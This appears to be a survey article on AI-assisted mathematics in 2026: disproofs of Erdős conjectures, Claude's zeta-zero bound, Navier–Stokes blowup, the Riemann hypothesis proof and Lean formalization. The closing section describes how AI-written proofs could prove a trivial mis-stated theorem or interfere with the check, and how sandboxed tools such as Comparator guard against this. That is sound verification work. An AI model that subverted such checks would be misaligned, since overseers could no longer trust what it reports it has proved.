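In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) illustrates the benefit of more dimensions with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, which has 26 distinct pairwise sums and 25 distinct differences. The gap is tiny, but lists of *d* numbers from this set have 26*ᵈ* sums and 25*ᵈ* differences, so the ratio of sums to differences grows with *d*.

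The rough calculation leaves out two difficulties, both of which were resolved with known mathematics. The first is that numbers in higher-degree systems often factor in more than one way, which can be handled by an argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The second is that the systems can become so sparse that the gain disappears. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives infinitely many systems that stay dense enough, and later work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna shows how to make chosen primes split in them. Finally, each number corresponds to a point with many complex coordinates, and keeping only one coordinate puts the points in the plane without changing the distances of 1.

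According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. It wrote the proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the presentation. Two OpenAI mathematicians and several outside experts checked the result. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that needs only one fixed prime.

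People had missed the counterexample partly because most experts believed the conjecture and had tried to prove it. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample, but only in number systems of limited degree. Will Sawin explains that changing the system gives no noticeable improvement while the degree stays fixed, so there was no hint that higher degrees would help. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but that they would have had no reason to try. This seems plausible, and it suggests that the model succeeded partly because it spent time on an unpopular approach. The result was still a major one, and Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

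Other mathematicians quickly improved and extended it. One explicit version of the nine mathematicians' proof gave a *δ* of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin reached 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). By early July the record was about 0.0358, still far below the upper limit of 1/3.

Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov used similar ideas to disprove another conjecture of Erdős, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). The conjecture said that in a large set of numbers, at least one of two counts, the number of different pairwise sums or the number of different pairwise products, must be nearly as large as possible. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums and 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have only 19 products but 55 sums, the most possible for ten numbers. The four mathematicians built sets of real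 numbers in which both counts fall well short of the maximum. In July, after people had already published a disproof, an AI agent using GPT-5.5 Pro produced disproofs of its own, according to *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026).

### More zeros on the critical line

On August 10, 2026 Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function. For complex numbers *s* with real part above 1, the function is

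ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of *s*. The places where it equals zero determine how the primes are distributed. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the Riemann hypothesis, still open that August, says that every zero has real part ½. These points form a vertical line, the critical line.

There are infinitely many zeros, so mathematicians measure the fraction on the line among zeros up to some height and ask what happens as the height increases. Earlier work had shown that this fraction is eventually at least about 41.6%. An unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

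Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would leave the Riemann hypothesis open. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are not perfect squares, although there are infinitely many squares. Squares make up 0.1% of the numbers up to a million and 0.0001% of those up to a trillion. Zeros off the line could be just as rare, and a single one would make the hypothesis false. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the number theorist James Maynard said that "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself. But he also thought that the problem Claude worked on had needed a new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

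Claude found this result, which nobody had asked for, while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's other messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic reports that the two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

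Claude's proof combines several earlier lines of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed methods for studying how the zeros are spaced that depended on assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, removed that assumption. Claude joined their results to a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, using an expression called a quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute positively and zeros off it negatively.

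The final step uses averages to estimate the number of independent contributions. In a simple inequality of this type, the square of a list's sum is at most the number of non-zero entries times the sum of their squares. If the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 20, at least 100/20 = 5 entries must be non-zero. Claude's version treats the positive and negative contributions together instead of separately, which Anthropic's mathematicians considered the important new step.

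Claude then searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, had copies of itself prove it again from scratch, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked it, and the outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston also examined the paper. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a version in Lean, which passed Comparator, the program that checks whether a formal proof establishes exactly the stated theorem.

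## Famous problems solved, September to December 2026

On September 8, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude's result on the zeta function, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem, and people had solved only one before. By the end of November, AI had also helped to prove the most famous of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

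### Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν* Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

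Suppose the starting velocity and the force are smooth, meaning that they and all their derivatives have no jumps or corners. The problem is whether the velocity always stays finite or can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* can concentrate motion into smaller and faster regions, while viscosity spreads it out again. In three dimensions, nobody could prove which effect is stronger. Because real fluids consist of molecules, a blowup in the equations would not mean that the velocity of water can become infinite.

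OpenAI's system proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force, which answers the question as the Clay Institute posed it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as about 90 years old.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow in layers. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea with an abstract equation *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* the force it needs:

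1. Start with a well-behaved flow that solves the equation for some smooth force.
2. Add a correction that varies over much shorter distances and appears only close to the intended blowup time. Choose it so that the new flow needs almost the same force as the old one.
3. Repeat this forever, with finer and finer corrections. The speeds add up to infinity, while the extra forces should add up to something smooth.

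The last requirement is the difficult one. Suppose, for example, that layer *k* varies over a distance of 2⁻ᵏ and adds a speed of 2ᵏ. Each derivative of the extra force is then about 2ᵏ times larger than the one before. If the extra force has size 8⁻ᵏ, it shrinks quickly from layer to layer, but its third derivative has size 1 in every layer and its fourth derivative grows, so the total force is not smooth. If its size is instead 2 to the power −*k*², every derivative eventually shrinks as *k* increases, and the total force is smooth.

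By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with a rough force. The step left for AI was to find layers that allow a smooth force.

### Ten thousand agents

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that nearly 100 agents, copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, first worked together on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blowup. OpenAI then used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they exchanged almost 5 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

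Shepherd (2026) reports in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that different groups of agents tried different versions of the problem. OpenAI fed the Euler result back into the search and used its coding tool, Codex, to pass ideas between groups.

The result was a 166-page paper, and another model produced a Lean version in 17 more hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares that time with the old estimate that formalizing one textbook page takes a 40-hour week. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, the work would have taken 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the work would have taken one person more than three years.

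### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted a statement about similar work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Using models from several companies, including OpenAI's, they had proved blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations and two simpler models of fluid flow. They had a Lean-verified proof for Euler by August 22. They called an early version of the papers "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" and wanted more time to make them readable, but they published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

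OpenAI doesn't deny that its choice of problem was influenced by rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The rumours were wrong, although the two said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. The disagreement is about what other information reached OpenAI. Buckmaster asked whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with Codex had informed the company's work.

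Bubeck denied it, telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The model had found that proof over the preceding weekend, after the date when Buckmaster believed the news had leaked. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) adds OpenAI's position that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI accepts that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the Euler problem first, but claims priority for Navier–Stokes.

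The similar methods are weak evidence of copying, since both teams built on published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. I give more weight to the rumour. Knowing that a good team has succeeded with a particular kind of problem is a valuable hint, as the AlphaEvolve experiments with Nikodym sets showed. OpenAI had that hint before it spent millions of dollars on the search. Outsiders can't establish from the two sides' statements whether it had anything more.

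### Blowup without a force

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced that a fluid flow can blow up without an outside force, a question left open by examples that use one. They announced this for the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the Navier–Stokes method as one that experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The next step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. As a simple example of this kind of argument, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more than 2, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.41 and 1.42. The proof is much harder for a fluid because it has to control every possible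 error in the approximation at once.

| Announced | Equations | Outside force | Who | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | Euler | smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Lean, with papers still in draft |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI's agents | 166-page paper and Lean |
| November 20 | Euler | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | readable paper and Lean |
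| November 20 | Navier–Stokes | none | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | rough paper and Lean |

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try. This was a better test of the model than Navier–Stokes because it covered many fields, cost far less per problem and showed roughly how many problems the model failed to solve.

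The counts below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which examined OpenAI's public repository on October 10. Later reports give other totals. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706. The larger number is presumably closer to a count of manuscripts, since many problems have more than one.

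| Outcome, by OpenAI's own classification | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Any published result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |

The model fully solved about one problem in 17, a much lower rate than readers might infer from the headline number. But these were open research problems, and Leech and colleagues note that 90 of them were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs.

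OpenAI estimated that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. This figure covers only the successes. If each failure used as much computing as a success, a full solution would have taken about 17 times as much computing, equivalent to 51 hours of use and costing $1,700 to $17,000. That is still far less than the millions of dollars for Navier–Stokes.

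By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. These are small numbers for 722 manuscripts, but few people could have read many of them closely in four days. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

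Before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped set up asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on private models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed the group's recommendations on publication but refused to stop the tests, arguing that it needed them to develop better tools for science.

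One of the results concerns polynomial equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but the same question for fractions was still open. The natural approach was to extend the 1970 result by finding equations that single out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find them. The model's 62-page proof extends the result without them, relying on two other new results from the same release.

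### No zeros above 7/8

In October's most striking result, OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros that matter all lie in the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. They are symmetric about the critical line in the middle, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either. This rules out a quarter of the strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge, and these slivers get narrower higher up. Unlike Claude's August result, the theorem gives no information about how many zeros are on the critical line.

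The positions of the zeros limit how irregular the primes can be. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for all the numbers up to *x* predicts how many of them are prime. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the prediction is wrong by at most about *x* to the power *θ*, apart from slowly growing factors. The Riemann hypothesis corresponds to *θ* = 1/2.

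| *x* | Primes up to *x* | Actual error | *x*^(1/2) | *x*^(7/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 | 1,000 | about 178,000 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | 1,000,000 | about 32 billion |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ | unknown | 10⁵⁰ | about 3 × 10⁸⁷ |

For primes up to a million, the 7/8 bound is useless because it is larger than the number of primes in that range. For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, it guarantees roughly the first ten digits of the predicted count, while the Riemann hypothesis guarantees more than 40.

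The theorem also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, which do for primes in arithmetic progressions what the zeta function does for all primes. One example is

1 − 1/3*ˢ* + 1/5*ˢ* − 1/7*ˢ* + …,

which compares primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5 and 13, with those that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11. For these functions, mathematicians had been unable to rule out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros extremely close to 1 that would distribute primes very unevenly between some progressions. Ruling them out had been a famous problem in its own right, and the 7/8 theorem does so in passing.

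The proof introduces a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by removing those with unwanted factors) and combines two existing methods of comparison. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing. The result has a Lean proof whose statement is only nine lines long. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved it would receive "an instant Fields Medal". The proof of the full hypothesis made the bound obsolete within seven weeks.

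### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation of a hypothesis that much of theoretical computer science had relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves up to three variables, for example "*x* or *y* or not *z*".

Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, or roughly 500 billion for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that such improvements have a limit. For some fixed number *c* greater than 1, every algorithm would need at least about *c*ⁿ steps on the hardest cases. The strong version of the hypothesis was that, as the conditions get longer, no method does essentially better than trying all 2ⁿ choices.

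The new algorithm takes 2^o(*n*) steps, which means that the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. As an illustration, not the algorithm's actual running time, an exponent of *n*/log₂ *n* would be about 102 for 1,024 variables instead of 1,024. The algorithm doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether problems like 3-SAT have truly fast algorithms. The exponent of a truly fast algorithm would have to grow only as fast as log *n*. A running time of *n*³, for example, corresponds to an exponent of 30 for 1,024 variables.

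The strong version implies the ordinary one, so both are false, and many theorems that assumed one or the other no longer support their conclusions. For example, the edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other, and the standard method for computing it takes about *n*² steps for texts of *n* letters. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no method is substantially faster if the strong version is true. Their proof is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think that a faster method is impossible.

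OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on October 16 without human input. The two companies' models refuted the hypothesis within a few weeks of each other, after people had relied on it for about 25 years.

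### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, the same day as the fluid results, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code in the archive, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib. The next day, after many independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities stated in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

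The archive proves five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, as already stated in Mathlib. The other four state the corresponding result for Dirichlet *L*-functions, that their zeros in the critical strip also have real part ½. Mathematicians call this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that many use the name for a claim about much broader families of functions. The broader cases are still open, although Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of them.

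Thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis, and they now hold without it. One well-known consequence is Robin's inequality. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of all the numbers that divide *n* is less than

1.7811 · *n* · ln ln *n*,

where 1.7811 is a rounded value of a known constant. The number 5,040 itself just fails, because its divisors add up to 19,344 and the formula gives about 19,237. Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so a single exception above 5,040 would have disproved it. Volunteers have combined the new proof with an earlier formalization to obtain the inequality in Lean.

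The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting each root as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold root at every solution of the equation, there can be at most 1,000/10 = 100 solutions, and a higher multiplicity would lower this limit.

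Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity using a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, so a sum up to 10,000 needs about 100.

Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. He has said that he recognized an OpenAI argument about Siegel zeros as a form of Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He then guided Claude to a situation that resembled a simpler case they already understood, and from that point Claude did much of the mathematics without him. Tao describes the model as internal. The work therefore differed both from most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt, and from proofs that a person plans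 and a machine fills in. Alpöge's announcement gave no figures for how many approaches failed or how much computing the work took.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, considers Alpöge perhaps the most successful individual at getting AI to prove new theorems. Calegari doesn't know how much of this success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. It's impossible to tell from the proof alone, because nobody outside Anthropic has tried the same problem with the same model.

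The final argument used only 6.6% of the archive's 17 million lines, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code but could remove only about 8%. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines and a more readable version in about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems.

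An explanation in ordinary mathematics was still incomplete in late November. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument himself, and his unpublished prose version was about 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein used three companies' AI models to write a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

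The timing surprised most people. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026.

### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof appeared. Masullo had begun the work about 12 years earlier as a graduate student at Stanford. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described the proof as "all human, with no AI" and wrote that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, had been reading it for months and that it looked good so far. Vakil, who is president of the American Mathematical Society, had planned to wait about a year while Masullo improved the text.

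About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) describes the draft's status as of November 25. Readers had reported a possible error in an important calculation and a step that does not follow. The part meant to reach the final conclusion was only a placeholder and did not state or prove the central theorem. Masullo said he knew the draft contained many errors and was not fit to circulate, but that the mathematics was finished. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

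As it stands, the draft does not prove the hypothesis. Calegari had doubted Masullo's claims since hearing rumours of them around 2017. He thought Vakil should not have posted the draft, because posting it implied an endorsement. A corrected version would still be valuable, since a second proof might use quite different ideas.

### Other results from October and November

Several other well-known problems fell in the same two months:

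- **Local smoothing.** This 1991 conjecture limits how sharply waves can focus. An OpenAI model proved it on October 18 and the company had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in each direction, and people had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.
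- **The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** In early November a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of its run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a long input. For most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer by reading exponentially fewer entries than an ordinary computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has passed Lean and that experts have understood it.
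- **Minimum spanning trees.** The problem is to connect all the points of a network as cheaply as possible. On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own work as checking, simplifying and explaining.
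- **Linear programming.** This is the task of finding the best solution under constraints such as a budget or a limited supply. On November 24 OpenAI released an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimization.
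- **The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** OpenAI solved the other one the same day. The allowed solutions of a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the standard simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture said that a fairly short route always connects any two corners. OpenAI's model disproved it, so a method that starts at an arbitrary corner and only follows edges can't always be fast, however well it chooses its route.

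## How machine-written proofs are translated and checked

Lean's developers and users accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, although nobody had read it from beginning to end. They could do this because AI could write millions of lines of formal mathematics, and because Lean's developers and users had agreed on how to test what such code proves. Both were very recent developments. In 2022 the best language models could translate only simple statements into formal language, and they usually made mistakes.

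### Translating statements in 2022

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues showed models a few competition problems in English, each paired with its Isabelle version, then asked them to translate the statement of a new problem, without a proof. The models had seen very little Isabelle in training. Its main archive of proofs made up at most 0.18% of the training data of Codex, the strongest model tested.

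One problem from the 1987 IMO asks for a proof that no function *f* from the non-negative whole numbers to themselves satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. Codex translated it perfectly. It wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and has "False" as its conclusion, a standard way to state that something does not exist.

This was one of Codex's better results. When the team read its translations of 150 problems from the MATH dataset, they judged 38 (25.3%) to be perfect. The most common fault, found in 46 translations, was a failure to match an ordinary phrase such as "the greatest possible value" to the right Isabelle definition. Missing or inconsistent assumptions appeared in 26, and syntax or type errors in 20. A proof assistant reports syntax errors immediately, but it can accept a statement with a missing assumption as well formed.

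The translations were still useful for training. Wu and colleagues used them for expert iteration, which raised a prover's score on miniF2F from 29.6% to 35.2%.

### From a textbook to Fermat's Last Theorem

Translating whole proofs became practical about three years later. Most of these milestones come from a list by Hales:

| Date | What AI formalized | Who | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem, on how common primes are | Math, Inc. | people gave guidance whenever the AI got stuck |
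| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook | Josef Urban | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| February 2026 | Densest packing of balls in 8 dimensions | a team of mathematicians, then Math, Inc. | AI completed a project begun in 2024 |
| March 2026 | The same problem in 24 dimensions | Math, Inc. | about 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| May 2026 | A large part of 26 textbooks | Meta | a project called ATLAS |
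| September 4, 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 8, 2026 | Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | OpenAI | released along with the new theorem |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize a proof in Lean, which people expected to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete formal proof in 11 days.

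The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, which organizes the work around a shared graph of theorems:

1. An agent posts the formal statement of a theorem that the project needs, with a description in ordinary language so that others can find and reuse it.
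2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written. This caught several false statements before anyone tried to prove them.
3. An agent proves the theorem with the help of other statements in the graph, and Lean checks the proof. Any of those statements that still lack proofs become tasks for other agents.

The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which makes compiling faster. The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a major theorem of Barry Mazur, but they finished the part they needed that evening.

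Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement. Claude built on existing work, including 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and another community project. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. The Flyspeck team averaged about 100 lines per person per working day, and at that rate the proof's 13 million lines would take more than 500 work-years. This comparison exaggerates the labor saved, since about 2.5 million of the lines are automatically generated boilerplate and a person would probably have written a much shorter proof.

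Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so mathematicians learned nothing new about it from the formal proof. Buzzard makes this point in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, but he considers the result very informative about what formalization can now do. Formalization matters most for new proofs that nobody has had time to check.

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

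In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 12, 2026), Buzzard gives four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has verified a theorem. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The first example below is Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the other two are for comparison.

```lean
-- False: the variables can be zero
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

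-- Correct
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n →
  a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

-- True, but trivial
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → c < a → 3 ≤ n →
  a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the first version is false. Lean still accepts the statement, but it has no valid proof, and anyone who tries to prove it will probably notice the mistake. The third version is more dangerous because it can be proved. It adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, so *cⁿ* is smaller than *aⁿ* and the theorem is obvious. A correct proof would pass every later check but would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

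A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with the original in a few minutes, but some statements depend on many new definitions. In November, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The start-up Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

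Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from the list and the classification would be false. But this reasoning does not rule out a definition so broad that it lets in groups that don't belong on the list, because the list would still cover every group and a proof could still exist.

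Buzzard also looked at the Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. This does not mean that the other results are wrong, and Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail his tests. But readers cannot assume that Lean has checked a paper's main result just because the paper comes with Lean code.

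### Compiling the code and finding what it proves

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, that is, whether Lean can process all of it without errors. For a small project, anyone can check this on a laptop. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

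Buzzard had first put the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so code presented as a proof could in principle delete files or interfere with the check.

The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have examined. In a project with millions of lines, the final theorem might look right but depend on a definition that was changed elsewhere. Lean's official guide recommends Comparator, the program that FrontierMath Erdős uses, for high-risk cases such as proofs submitted for prizes or written by AI that may not be trustworthy. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. According to an earlier version of the guide, Comparator then builds the submitted project in a sandbox and exports the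 proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, where the project's code can no longer affect the result, it compares the submitted theorem's statement with the one in the challenge file and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel.

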